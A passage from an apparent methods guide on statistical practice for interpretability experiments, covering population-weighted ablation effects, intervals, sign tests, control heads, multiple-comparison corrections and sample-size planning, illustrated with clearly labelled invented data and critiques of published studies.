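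The main thing to publish is a file with one row for every context. Each row contains the full text, the document or template it came from, the band, the target's probability before and after the intervention, and the change in log-odds. For a patching study, it also contains the source prompt. For example, a row might show that the target's probability after "The Colosseum is in" was 0.30 normally and 0.16 without head H, a fall of 0.8 in log-odds. Contexts that the researcher excluded also get a row, with the reason for excluding them.

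The full texts let other people look for explanations that the original researcher didn't consider. Dotsinski and colleagues needed the original 10,000 prompts to discover that car and computer names drove a published result.

The next item is a plot of the effect against the starting probability, with a dot for each context. A log-odds scale on the horizontal axis keeps the contexts below 0.01 from all piling up at the left edge. A line at zero effect and a mark for each band's mean make the plot easier to read.

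*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) plots results for individual prompts on the John and Mary circuit in GPT-2 small. The original paper on the circuit had reported that it recovers 87% of the full model's logit difference. On single prompts, recovery for the middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit also did better when the repeated name came first.

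Even the average depended on the order of the arithmetic. The discoverers averaged the logit differences and then computed a percentage. When Miller and colleagues computed a percentage for each prompt and then averaged, the result was substantially higher. They encourage researchers to report the worst case along with the average. When effects are measured as changes in log-odds, the worst case is the context whose effect goes furthest against the claim, and its text is often the most informative line in the report.

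### Twenty invented effects

Suppose a researcher removes head H in 20 contexts, four from each band. All the numbers in this table, including the population shares, are invented. Each effect is a fall in log-odds, so a positive number means that H supports the target (a fall of 0.8 is a d(c) of −0.8).

| Starting probability | Falls in log-odds | Mean | Positive | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
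| 0.001–0.01 | 0.2, −0.1, −0.3, 0.1 | −0.025 | 2 of 4 | 70% |
| 0.01–0.1 | 0.4, 0.3, −0.2, 0.5 | 0.25 | 3 of 4 | 15% |
| 0.1–0.5 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.70 | 4 of 4 | 8% |
| 0.5–0.9 | 1.1, 0.9, 1.3, 0.7 | 1.00 | 4 of 4 | 4% |
| 0.9–0.99 | 1.2, 0.8, 1.5, 0.9 | 1.10 | 4 of 4 | 3% |

The simplest pooled effect is the equal-band mean:

(−0.025 + 0.25 + 0.70 + 1.00 + 1.10) / 5 = 0.605

This is also the plain average of the 20 effects, because each band has four. Of the 20 effects, 17 (85%) are positive, which would be unlikely in 20 flips of a fair coin (p = 0.003). In a paper that reported only these pooled results, H would appear to clearly support the target.

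But the sample contains as many contexts from the top band as from the bottom one, while the population contains 23 times as many from the bottom band. To estimate the average over the population, the researcher multiplies each band's mean by the band's share and adds up the results:

0.70 × (−0.025) + 0.15 × 0.25 + 0.08 × 0.70 + 0.04 × 1.00 + 0.03 × 1.10 = 0.149

The population average is therefore about a quarter of the equal-band mean. The same weights apply to prevalence:

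0.70 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.75 + (0.08 + 0.04 + 0.03) × 1.00 = 0.6125

The estimated prevalence is 61%, not 85%. It also depends on the threshold for a positive effect. If the researcher had decided beforehand to ignore falls smaller than 0.25, 15 of the 20 contexts would still count as positive, but they represent only 26% of the population.

The shares come from counting positions in the pool, so they are usually known far more precisely than the effects. If the researcher drew documents at random and took one position from each, the researcher also needs to weight each context within its band by the number of candidates in its document.

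### How uncertain the pooled effect is

A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if the researcher drew a new sample of the same design. For a weighted mean of bands, the formula is

SE = √( Σ W² s² / n )

where W is a band's share of the population, s² is the variance of the effects within it and n is the number of contexts drawn from it. In the bottom band, the four effects differ from their mean by 0.225, −0.075, −0.275 and 0.125. Their squares add up to 0.1475, and dividing by n − 1, which is 3, gives a variance of 0.049. This band contributes 0.70² × 0.049 / 4, or 0.0060, to the sum, while the other four together contribute only 0.0006. The standard error is the square root of 0.0067, about 0.08.

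The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here −0.01 to 0.31. That is too narrow, because 90% of the variance comes from a band whose spread the researcher estimated from four contexts. The t distribution allows for this. A standard approximation gives 3.6 degrees of freedom for these data, which raises the multiplier to 2.9 and widens the interval to −0.09 to 0.38. Both intervals include zero.

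The equal-band mean has a standard error of 0.06 and an interval of 0.48 to 0.73. The same 20 measurements estimate this mean well but leave the results for individual bands uncertain.

| Claim about removing H | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It lowers the target's log-odds on average, counting each band equally | 0.605 (0.48 to 0.73) | Supported |
| It lowers them on average over the population | 0.149 (−0.09 to 0.38) | Undecided |
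| It lowers them in most contexts in the population | 61% | Undecided |
| It lowers them in every context | Three effects go the other way | Refuted |

A claim limited to the part of the population where the target starts at 0.1 or higher would have stronger support. The weighted mean there is 0.86, with a standard error of 0.07. This is strong evidence only if the researcher named that population in advance.

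The 61% is even less certain than it looks. The standard confidence interval for a proportion relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated test results for language models to test this formula. With 100 questions, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. When every answer is right, the formula gives an interval of zero width.

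In the invented data, it would have zero width for the top three bands, where all the effects are positive. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one instead. The Wilson interval is 51% to 100% for four out of four, and 15% to 85% for the bottom band's two out of four. Even if the other bands' proportions were exactly right, uncertainty about the bottom band alone would allow a population prevalence anywhere from 37% to 86%, so the data neither rule out nor support the naive 85%.

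### Mean or median

The mean corresponds to the average claim. The median, the value with half of the contexts on each side, corresponds to the prevalence claim, because a median above zero means the effect is positive in more than half of the contexts. The unweighted median of the 20 effects is 0.65. Weighting by population lowers it to 0.1, because each bottom-band context represents 17.5% of the population and each top-band context represents 0.75%.

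Whether the mean or the median is better depends on what the researcher wants to know. In the earlier example, where a head opposes the target slightly in 90 contexts and supports it strongly in ten, the mean and median have opposite signs. The median doesn't reflect the ten contexts where the head matters most, and the mean has the wrong sign for a typical context. Reporting both adds only one number, and a large gap between them is a reason to check the plot.

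### Bootstrapping within bands

The bootstrap can replace the formula. The researcher draws four effects with replacement from the four in the bottom band, does the same in each other band, and computes the weighted mean. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of these means forms the percentile interval. Drawing 20 effects from all the bands mixed together would be a mistake, because the original design fixed the number in each band and the resamples should too.

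*What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) recommends at least 10,000 resamples for routine use, so that two people with the same data don't reach different conclusions by chance. It also warns that bootstrap standard errors for a mean are too small by a factor of √((n−1)/n). In a banded design, n is the number of contexts in a band, not the total, so the bias can be large. In the guide's example, a survey of welfare fraud with two people in each group, the standard errors were about 30% too small.

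With four contexts per band, the factor is 0.87, so the bootstrap standard error of the population average is 0.071 instead of 0.082. The percentile interval runs from just above zero to about 0.28. A researcher who relied on it would report a positive average effect, although the formula, applied to the same 20 numbers, does not establish that the effect is positive. Multiplying the bootstrap standard error by √(4/3) removes this bias, but four contexts are still too few to describe a band that makes up 70% of the population.

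*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the bootstrap as unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. The standard error of a weighted mean of bands has a simple formula, so the bootstrap adds little there. It is more useful for a ratio of two means, or when contexts come in groups. It works poorly for the median of a small sample, because the resampled medians repeat the same few observed values.

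When contexts come in groups, such as several from the same document or template, the researcher has to resample the groups. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) notes that its 348 continuations are not independent observations, because each question had several. It therefore averages the results for each question, then resamples the questions 5,000 times, separately within mathematics and health, and gives the two subjects equal weight.

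*Adding Error Bars to Evals* reports that standard errors on two popular tests were up to three times larger when the calculation accounted for groups of related questions. It recommends reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions. A paper on head H could similarly report "200 contexts from 14 templates".

### A model in which the effect varies

A mixed model is a regression that allows for groups in the data. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026) uses one to study how system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's question, change a model's answers. In the usual notation, its formula is

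metric ~ condition + model + (1 | query id)

The formula's last term gives each query its own baseline, since some queries get longer answers than others whatever the instructions. In one condition, answers were 83.8 tokens longer on average. The formula treats the condition's effect as the same for every query, so it can't show whether every answer grew by about that much or only some did.

For a claim about contexts, that difference is the thing to find out. The model therefore needs an effect that can vary:

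s = α + a(c) + (β + b(c)) · x

Here s is the target's log-odds, and x is 1 with the intervention and 0 without it. The term a(c) is the baseline of context c, β is the average effect, and b(c) is how much the effect in context c differs from that average. In the notation above, the last term becomes (1 + condition | context).

Subtracting the two runs for a context removes the baseline and leaves d(c) = β + b(c). In a plain ablation study, each context has one difference and almost no measurement noise, so the list of effects already contains everything a mixed model could estimate. Fitting software may even return an error, because it can't separate b(c) from random error with only one difference per context.

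The mixed model is useful when each context provides several effects, such as patches from ten source prompts, or when each document provides several contexts, because it can then estimate how much of the variation lies between documents and how much within them. Bowyer and colleagues found that in small samples even the standard correction for grouped data gave confidence intervals that were too narrow, and they recommend a Bayesian model with a separate level for the groups.

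A statistical model can also share information between bands by assuming that the invented effects scatter equally around their own band's mean. All 20 contexts then help to estimate that scatter, which has a standard deviation of 0.26. The population average stays at 0.149, with a standard error of 0.095 and an interval of −0.05 to 0.35. Four contexts per band are too few to check the assumption of equal scatter.

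A mixed model still needs the population weights. If the researcher enters the 20 effects without bands or weights, the mixed model estimates an average effect of 0.605, because the data don't include the bottom band's 70% share of the population.

### The average effect and the next context

The intervals so far describe an average, so they get narrower as the researcher adds contexts, even if the effects vary as much as ever. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) includes experiments on how models represent weekdays and months. Its error bars were narrower for months because there were 1,584 effects for months and 294 for weekdays. If the effects varied equally in both sets, the difference in sample size alone would make the bars for months 2.3 times narrower. A reader could easily mistake the narrower bars for evidence that the intervention works more consistently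 on months.

Those effects probably aren't independent either. There are 12 × 12 × 11 of them for months and 7 × 7 × 6 for weekdays, so the same few months and weekdays recur throughout, but the formula for the bars treats every value as independent.

The standard deviation describes the variation between contexts, and the standard error describes the uncertainty of their mean. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reprints the author checklist of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The checklist asks authors to state which of the two an error bar shows, how they calculated it and what source of variation it captures. It also warns against symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, such as a prevalence above 100%.

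Someone who wants to know what H will do in a context nobody has tested needs a prediction interval. Medical statisticians use these when they combine trials of a treatment whose effect differs from one trial to the next. Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, give the formula as

mean ± t · √(τ² + SE²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true effects and SE is the standard error of their mean. With more trials SE shrinks towards zero, but τ doesn't.

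Siemens and colleagues give the example of 22 trials of exercise for people with heart failure, scored on a questionnaire where lower means a better quality of life. The average change was −7.39 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −10.30 to −4.47. The prediction interval ran from −19.95 to 5.18. The average benefit is well established, but exercise may have no effect or do slight harm in a comparable new trial. They also estimate that 65.2% of comparable trials would have a benefit of at least 5 points, which is large enough to matter, and that 2.6% would have a harm of at least 5 points. These shares are closely related to the prevalence of an effect across contexts.

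For contexts, τ is the spread of the effects and each context takes the place of a trial. These are the intervals for the invented data, assuming a bell curve with the shared standard deviation of 0.26:

| Starting probability | Mean fall | 95% interval for the mean | 95% prediction for a new context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001–0.01 | −0.025 | −0.31 to 0.26 | −0.65 to 0.60 |
| 0.01–0.1 | 0.25 | −0.03 to 0.53 | −0.38 to 0.88 |
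| 0.1–0.5 | 0.70 | 0.42 to 0.98 | 0.07 to 1.33 |
| 0.5–0.9 | 1.00 | 0.72 to 1.28 | 0.37 to 1.63 |
| 0.9–0.99 | 1.10 | 0.82 to 1.38 | 0.47 to 1.73 |

A researcher could predict the direction of the effect in a new context from any of the top three bands, but in the bottom two it could go either way. With unlimited contexts, the intervals in the third column would shrink to a point, while those in the fourth would still be about 1 wide.

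*When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* shows that the usual prediction interval depends on the assumption of a bell curve. A single interval for the whole population would suit these data badly, because 85% of the population is in two bands with means near zero and the rest is in three bands with much larger means. Predictions within each band avoid the worst of this mismatch.

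A prediction also applies only to contexts like those in the sample. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* requires the new case to be similar enough to have been eligible for the original analysis. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* recommends caution with prediction intervals even when their average coverage is roughly right.

### A pooled rate of 25%

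*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) is a good published case for checking a pooled result. Young studied language models that update a memory matrix with every token. In one experiment on Qwen3.5-0.8B, he chose a target token, calculated a change to the memory that should favour it, and wrote that change at three consecutive positions. The model then generated 20 tokens, always choosing the most likely one. Young counted a success if the target appeared at least once.

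At the dose that worked best, this raised the rate of target appearance from 8.3% to 25.0% over 1,200 trials. The trials covered four classes of target with 300 trials each:

| Class of target | Target appears, unedited | Target appears, edited |
|---|---|---|
| Initially ranked 100–1000 by the model | 33.3% | 100% |
| Frequent words that don't fit the context | 0% | 0% |
| Rare words | 0% | 0% |
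| Related words that don't fit the context | 0% | 0% |
| All classes pooled | 8.3% | 25.0% |

The edit always worked in one class and never in the other three, so the pooled rate of 25% is just the first class's share of the trials. If Young had given that class half of the trials, the pooled rate would have been 50%. The abstract reports the 100% rate but omits the three classes at zero. Young does report the results for all four classes in an appendix.

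Even without any edit, a third of the continuations in the successful class contained the target, because a token that ranks low at the first step can still appear at any of the next 19 steps. Relative to this baseline, the improvement is 67 percentage points, not 100.

The edit had an effect despite the zeros. It moved the rare targets up by a median of 16,800 places in the model's ranking and the frequent ones by 17,526, but they had started so low that they never became the most likely token. Plotting the change in each target's log-odds against its starting probability would have shown the effect directly.

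One number in Young's main table looks doubtful. For the increase in the target's first-step log-probability after the edit, the table gives +1.27 both for the successful class and for all classes together. The appendix gives +1.27 as the median over all 1,200 trials, with no separate figures for the classes. A class and the whole set can have the same median by coincidence, but that would be odd with classes this different, so someone may have copied the pooled figure into both rows. Readers could check this if they had a file with one row per trial.

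The 300 trials per class also provide less information than 300 separate contexts would. The design used 30 prompts, five positions in each and eight targets, which leaves ten trials per prompt in each class. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, discusses this problem and gives the standard formula for how much such repetition inflates the variance of a mean, 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of trials per prompt and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ were 0.5, the variance would be 5.5 times larger and the 300 trials would be equivalent to about 55 independent ones. If ρ were 1, they would be equivalent to 30.

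The trial outcomes appear to be highly correlated. In the successful class, the target appeared in exactly 100 of the 300 trials without the edit, and in 200, 300 and 200 trials at the three doses. Independent trials would hardly ever produce four such round counts. The outcomes must have changed in large blocks, so there may be very few independent results.

Young's main experiment handles this better. He replaced single updates to the memory with patterns learned from many updates, and compared the damage with the damage from deleting the update. The learned pattern did less damage at 92.4% of 4,851 positions. Treating the positions as independent gives an interval of 91.6% to 93.1%. Young also resampled whole patterns, keeping each pattern's positions together, and got an interval twice as wide, from 90.9% to 93.9%. At the one attention head where he tested 87 patterns separately, the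 success rate averaged 89.8% but ranged from 60.9% to 100% across patterns.

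## Sign tests across contexts

Removing head H lowered the target's log-odds in 17 of the 20 invented contexts. A sign test gives the probability of a count at least this uneven if rises and falls were equally likely. The test ignores effect size, so one extreme context can't decide the result, but a pass doesn't show that the effects are large.

### Counting against a coin

The researcher first writes down the claimed direction, here that removing H lowers the target's log-odds. They then count the contexts where the effect has that direction (k) out of the total (n), and compute the probability that n flips of a fair coin would give at least k heads:

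p = [C(n, k) + C(n, k+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k contexts out of n. For 17 of 20, this gives

p = (1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 1,048,576 = 1,351 / 1,048,576 = 0.0013.

This p-value is one-sided. A researcher who would have reported a consistent effect in either direction needs the two-sided value, which is twice as large (0.0026). Picking the direction after seeing the results and then reporting the one-sided value doubles the false positive rate.

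The researcher also needs a rule for ties, which are effects that are zero or too small to count. The usual textbook rule is to drop them. If changes smaller than 0.25 count as ties, the invented data contain 15 positive effects, one negative effect and four ties. Dropping the ties leaves 15 positive effects out of 16, with a p-value of 0.0003. Counting them as failures gives 15 out of 20, with a p-value of 0.021. Counting ties as failures suits the claim that H supports the target in most contexts, because a context where H does nothing is evidence against that claim. Dropping them only makes sense for a claim about the contexts where H does something.

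This table gives the number of effects that must have the claimed direction. The last column is for a researcher who has tested 144 heads.

| Contexts | One-sided, 0.05 | Two-sided, 0.05 | One-sided, 0.05/144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| 5 | 5 | impossible | impossible |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | impossible |
| 8 | 7 | 8 | impossible |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | impossible |
| 12 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
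| 20 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| 50 | 32 | 33 | 38 |
| 100 | 59 | 61 | 68 |

A one-sided sign test on four contexts can never reach p = 0.05, because even four out of four has a probability of 1/16, or 0.0625, by chance. The invented design has four contexts in each band, so the test can reach significance on the whole sample but not on any single band. With five contexts per band, a band would pass if all five agreed, with a p-value of 0.031. If the researcher tests all five bands and corrects the threshold to 0.01, each band needs at least seven contexts.

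The researcher must also fix the number of contexts in advance. Someone who checks the one-sided p-value after every context from the fifth to the twentieth, and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05, will get a false positive almost 10% of the time. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, points out that interpretability researchers often monitor results this way, and proposes intervals that remain valid however often they check. But Asiaee's simplest 95% interval needs 21 unanimous contexts to show that the prevalence is above one half, while a two-sided sign test with a fixed sample needs six. In Asiaee's experiments, a more refined version needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs than the simple one.

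### What a pass means

A pass means that more than half of contexts like those in the sample probably go in the claimed direction. It does not establish that the share is 85%, as observed, and it is not evidence that the effect is universal. If the true share were 66%, 17 or more of 20 contexts would still go in the claimed direction about 5% of the time, so the data only rule out shares below roughly that level. The p-value also doesn't depend on the size of the effects, so it would be the same if all 17 falls were 0.01 instead of 0.5 or 1.

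After equal-band sampling, "contexts like those in the sample" means an artificial mixture with a fifth of the contexts in each band. Suppose H supports the target in every context in the top four bands but in only a quarter of those in the bottom band. H is then expected to support the target in 17 of the 20 sampled contexts. But in the invented population, 70% of contexts are in the bottom band, so H supports the target in only 47.5% of all contexts. The sign test would usually pass even though the prevalence claim about the population is false. To test that claim, the researcher needs either the weighted prevalence with its interval or a separate random sample from the population.

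The test also assumes that the contexts are independent, so ten edits of one sentence can't count as ten coin flips.

### Tests that also use the sizes

The common alternatives take the size of each effect into account. The last column shows each test's result for the same 20 invented effects. All four results apply to the equal-band mixture.

| Test | What it does | What it assumes besides independence | One-sided p |
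|---|---|---|---|
| Sign test | Counts effects in the claimed direction | Nothing about the shape of the distribution | 0.0013 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | Ranks effects by size, then adds up the ranks of those with each sign | Effects spread symmetrically around their centre | 0.00005 |
| Sign-flip permutation test | Flips the signs at random many times and compares the means with the real one | If H has no overall effect, a rise and a fall of the same size are equally likely | 0.00005 |
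| t-test | Divides the mean by its standard error | Effects follow a bell curve, or the sample is large | 0.00002 |

The three negative effects (−0.1, −0.2 and −0.3) are among the six smallest of the 20 in magnitude. The sign test gives them as much weight as any other effect, while the other three tests give them very little and therefore yield much stronger evidence.

If effects follow a bell curve, a t-test on about 64 contexts or a Wilcoxon test on about 67 has roughly as much power (chance of detecting a real effect) as a sign test on 100. These numbers are approximations for large samples and small effects. If a few effects are far larger than the rest, a t-test may instead need twice as many contexts as a sign test.

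The tests can also support opposite conclusions. In an earlier example, removing a head raised the target's log-odds by 0.1 in 90 contexts and lowered them by 3 in the other 10. The t-test gives evidence that the head supports the target on average (two-sided p = 0.03). The sign test and the Wilcoxon test both give overwhelming evidence that it opposes the target in most contexts. Researchers should therefore choose a test based on whether their claim is about the average effect or its prevalence, before seeing the p-values.

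With very few contexts, only the t-test can reach a p-value of 0.05. For the four effects in the top band, it gives a one-sided p-value of 0.003, whereas the Wilcoxon and sign-flip tests cannot go below 1/16. The t-test can go lower because it assumes the effects are normally distributed, and four values are too few to check that assumption.

### When a fair coin is the wrong comparison

Comparing the results to a fair coin is reasonable if removing an irrelevant head would raise the target's log-odds as often as lower them. This may not hold if removing heads causes general damage. Suppose removing almost any head from the same layer lowers the target's log-odds in 80% of the sampled contexts. Removing an unremarkable head would then lower them in at least 17 of 20 contexts about 41% of the time.

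We propose applying the sign test to the difference between H's effect and that of a matched random head, the control, in each context. If removing H lowers the log-odds by 0.8 and removing the control lowers them by 0.5, H's effect is larger by 0.3. A pass then shows that H has a larger effect than the control in most contexts.

Random control heads, like other random controls, need more than one draw. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) originally used one draw per condition. In one Pythia 1B case, the controls had a large effect, and eight more draws showed that this effect depended mostly on which heads were drawn. The paper therefore recommends at least five draws whenever the controls have a large effect or one with an unexpected sign. With several controls, the researcher can subtract their median effect in each context.

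Even then, H may not be special. About half of all heads have a larger effect than the typical head, and with enough contexts many of them would pass. To show that H is unusual, the researcher can compare its average effect with those of B controls and compute

p = (1 + number of controls with at least as large an effect) / (B + 1).

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this formula for comparing a finding with what the same method finds in models with randomised weights or data with shuffled labels. Each layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads, so if the controls are the other 11 heads in H's layer, p can't go below 1/12, or 0.083. To get a lower p, the researcher has to add controls from neighbouring layers or compare sets of heads.

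*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) tested attention heads in GPT-2 small on prompts that repeat a four-word sequence, where the model should predict the fourth word. The study chose the five heads with the largest effects on 100 examples, then measured their effects on another 100. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.05 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of five heads had as large an average effect, which gives a p-value of 1/1,001.

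That result doesn't show that the five heads are specific to copying. When Huang subtracted each head's effect on simple addition problems, the advantage over random heads became uncertain (p = 0.078). It was weaker still in a planned repetition with 500 examples (p = 0.274), although the smaller DistilGPT2 passed the same test (p = 0.001). Huang also found that a common way of coding the ablation zeroes the wrong numbers, because it acts after the model has mixed the heads' outputs. None of the top five heads under the faulty version were in the top five under the correct one. No test on the resulting effects would reveal such a mistake, since the wrong intervention can also have consistent effects.

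Choosing how to match the controls still takes judgement. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) requires a patching effect to beat two controls. One patches the same number of random heads from outside the circuit, and the other patches the circuit's heads from a prompt with the same rule but different words. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) compared sets of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads text and images, with two kinds of random sets. One set of heads beat all 20 controls that matched it in both layer and attention to the image, but not all 20 that matched it in layer alone. Closer matching made the result look better, which is a reason to choose the matching rule in advance or report the results under both rules.

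### Screening 144 heads

Researchers rarely begin with one head. GPT-2 small has 144, and if none of them had a consistent effect, up to seven would still be expected to pass a test at 0.05. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests:

0.05 / 144 = 0.00035

Eleven positive effects out of 11 have a one-sided probability of 1/2,048, or 0.00049, which is still too high. Twelve out of 12 have a probability of 1/4,096, or 0.00024, so a head needs at least 12 contexts even if every effect is positive. With 20 contexts, it needs at least 18 positive effects. Head H, with 17 of 20, would fail if the researcher had found it by testing every head on those contexts. The correction has to cover every head the researcher tested, including those the paper doesn't mention.

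Balogh (2026) used this threshold in *The Anxiety of Influence* to look for heads in GPT-2 small that attend to earlier occurrences of a repeated word. Four heads passed, with p-values below 10⁻²⁰. But a further experiment with text of fixed length showed that one of them attends to earlier text whether or not the word has occurred before. Correcting for 144 tests protects against heads that pass by chance, but not against heads that respond consistently to something other than repetition.

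A less strict option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) did this at 5% in one part of its analysis, where 38 of 160 tests passed. We would expect at most about two of those 38 to be false positives. This method is reasonable for choosing heads to study further, but less so for a claim about one head.

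For a claim about one head, it is usually better to screen all 144 heads on the development contexts, choose one, and test only that head on the test contexts. Because the search didn't use the test contexts, the threshold is 0.05 again, and an effect with the same sign in all five test contexts can pass.

### Sign counts in two recent studies

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of test to how language models assign responsibility and blame. The researchers gave five small open models stories in which someone causes harm and asked for a judgement of "no", "low", "medium" or "high". They then changed the models' activations along directions associated with five properties, such as whether the person acted intentionally. Psychological theory predicts that strengthening such a property raises the judgement and weakening it lowers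 it.

Each question counted as one success or failure. If the original judgement was "low" or "medium", the researchers changed the activations in both directions, and the question counted as a success only if both changes moved the judgement as predicted. Ties counted as failures. The researchers applied a one-sided exact binomial test with a null of one half and required a p-value below 0.01 in each of three comparisons: with the unedited model, with a random direction of the same size, and with a direction learned from shuffled labels. The last two comparisons use matched controls for each question, as proposed above for heads.

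Of the 50 combinations of model, property and type of judgement, 33 passed when the intervention was 60% of the way through the model, but only six passed at 20%. The test is very strict. A change too weak to alter the chosen word usually ends in a tie, which does not count as a success, so a direction with no effect would succeed on almost no questions, far below the rate of one half assumed by the null hypothesis. Even a direction that works on 40% of questions would fail. Yu and colleagues therefore say that failing the test does not show that a property has no influence.

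They also warn that their p-values don't account for dependence among questions from the same scenario. This matters because the controlled half of their data comes from only 11 templates covering eight types of scenario, and the same story yields questions about several people. If each scenario type counted as one observation, all eight would have to agree to give a p-value below 0.01.

The second study, *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026), reports a percentage that looks similar but is not a test. Goworek and Dubossarsky told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to read one word as another, such as "mouse" as "letter". They then inserted a sentence using one of the words and measured how the probability of each word changed in a later gap. They did this for 870 ordered word pairs, averaging the results over ten sentences per pair. Their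 "sign agreement" is the share of pairs whose change has the same sign as the mean change, with a change of zero counting as half.

Because the direction comes from the data, agreement tends to exceed 50% even when the effects have no consistent direction. For 20 independent effects drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, agreement would average 57%. For 870 independent effects, the excess would be only about one percentage point, but the 870 pairs here aren't independent because they come from just 30 words, each of which appears in 58 pairs. A sign test that treated them as 870 coin flips would pass at 53% agreement. Goworek and Dubossarsky call the measure descriptive and say that the pairs are not fully independent. As a description, it helps readers see how often individual pairs follow the average.

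### Testing whole circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) is the most ambitious attempt to bring such tests into interpretability. It sets out tests for what a good circuit should do and applies them to six published circuits. Two of these came from models compiled from known programs, two from GPT-2 small and two from smaller models.

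Their equivalence test is a sign test with a margin. For each input, it records whether the circuit or the full model does better at the task. The null hypothesis is that the circuit does better on 40% to 60% of inputs. All four circuits from trained models failed the test. The circuit for the John and Mary task did better on 24% of inputs, and the other three on 3% to 10%. The compiled circuits matched their models exactly, so every input was a tie and the sign test couldn't be applied.

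A circuit passes this test unless the null is rejected, so passing is easier with a small sample. A circuit that won on two of ten inputs would pass, with a p-value of about 0.18. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their tests miss a real difference. To claim that a circuit matches the model, a researcher should instead have to show that the circuit's share of wins lies within the margin, which takes many more inputs.

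Another of their tests compares a circuit with 100 random ones and checks whether it is more faithful than a random circuit over 90% of the time, instead of over half the time. To pass at the 0.05 level, the circuit must be more faithful than at least 96 of the 100. The John and Mary circuit and the greater-than circuit passed even when the random circuits were 90% of the model's size. But this test averages faithfulness over all inputs before sampling circuits, so passing it doesn't show how the circuit varies from one context to the next.

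They also tested whether circuits contain redundant edges, which could be removed without loss, using a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges. Here the correction favors the circuit, because it makes redundant edges harder to detect. Even so, about half of the greater-than circuit's edges could be removed without making it less faithful. The paper's main text says that the Python documentation circuit passes this test, but an appendix says that it fails and that fewer than half of its edges matter.

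*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) makes the idea of a minimal circuit more precise by separating minimality into four versions, with proofs. It cites Shi and colleagues among those who treat minimality as an important guarantee. The weakest version requires only that the circuit have at least one component whose removal breaks it, and a stronger one requires this of every component. Even the stronger version can miss redundancy if it checks components one at a time, because two components that cancel each other out may both seem essential although removing them together would change nothing.

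Shi and colleagues test an already identified circuit without accounting for the search that found it. The newer *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* accounts for the search by repeating its entire selection procedure on data with labels randomly swapped within each pair of prompts, then checking whether the real result is better than those from the swapped data. The paper adds that rejecting this null doesn't establish that the selected heads are the smallest possible set or the only one, or show what their response means.

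## How many contexts are enough

The number of contexts needed depends on the kind of claim. A claim about a single context needs only that context. For other claims, the researcher uses the formulas below to choose a number and records it before looking at the test contexts. The formulas are standard statistics, but applying them to contexts is a proposal. They all assume that the contexts are independent and drawn from the population the claim covers.

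### Direction

Suppose the claim is that removing head H lowers the target's log-odds in most contexts. The power of the sign test, its chance of passing if this is true, depends on the true prevalence, π. A one-sided test on 20 contexts needs at least 15 to agree, so its power is

C(20, 15) π¹⁵ (1 − π)⁵ + … + π²⁰

The table gives the power for several sample sizes, with the number of contexts that must agree in brackets.

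| True prevalence | 10 contexts (9) | 18 contexts (13) | 20 contexts (15) | 37 contexts (24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5% | 21% | 13% | 33% |
| 0.7 | 15% | 53% | 42% | 81% |
| 0.8 | 38% | 87% | 80% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 74% | 99% | 99% | over 99% |

Twenty contexts are enough for 80% power if H works in 80% of the population. If H works in 70%, the claim is still true, but a test on 20 contexts will fail to confirm it more often than not. Reaching 80% power takes 37 contexts if H works in 70% of the population, and about 160 if it works in 60%.

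A test on 18 contexts does better than one on 20 because the required count must be a whole number. With 20 contexts, 14 just misses the threshold (p = 0.058), so the test requires 15 and is stricter than it needs to be. Its false positive rate is only 2.1%, against 4.8% for the test on 18. The exact numbers are worth checking before choosing a round number of contexts.

A weak test also inflates the results that pass it. According to *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, a tutorial for psychologists, underpowered studies usually miss true effects and overstate the ones they find. With ten contexts, for example, the sign test passes only when at least nine agree. If the true prevalence is 0.7, that happens 15% of the time, and the passing studies show 92% agreement on average. A reader who sees only those studies will think H is far more reliable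 than it is.

The assumed prevalence can come from the development contexts, but a handful of contexts gives a poor estimate. It is safer to plan for the lowest prevalence that would still make the claim interesting.

### Prevalence

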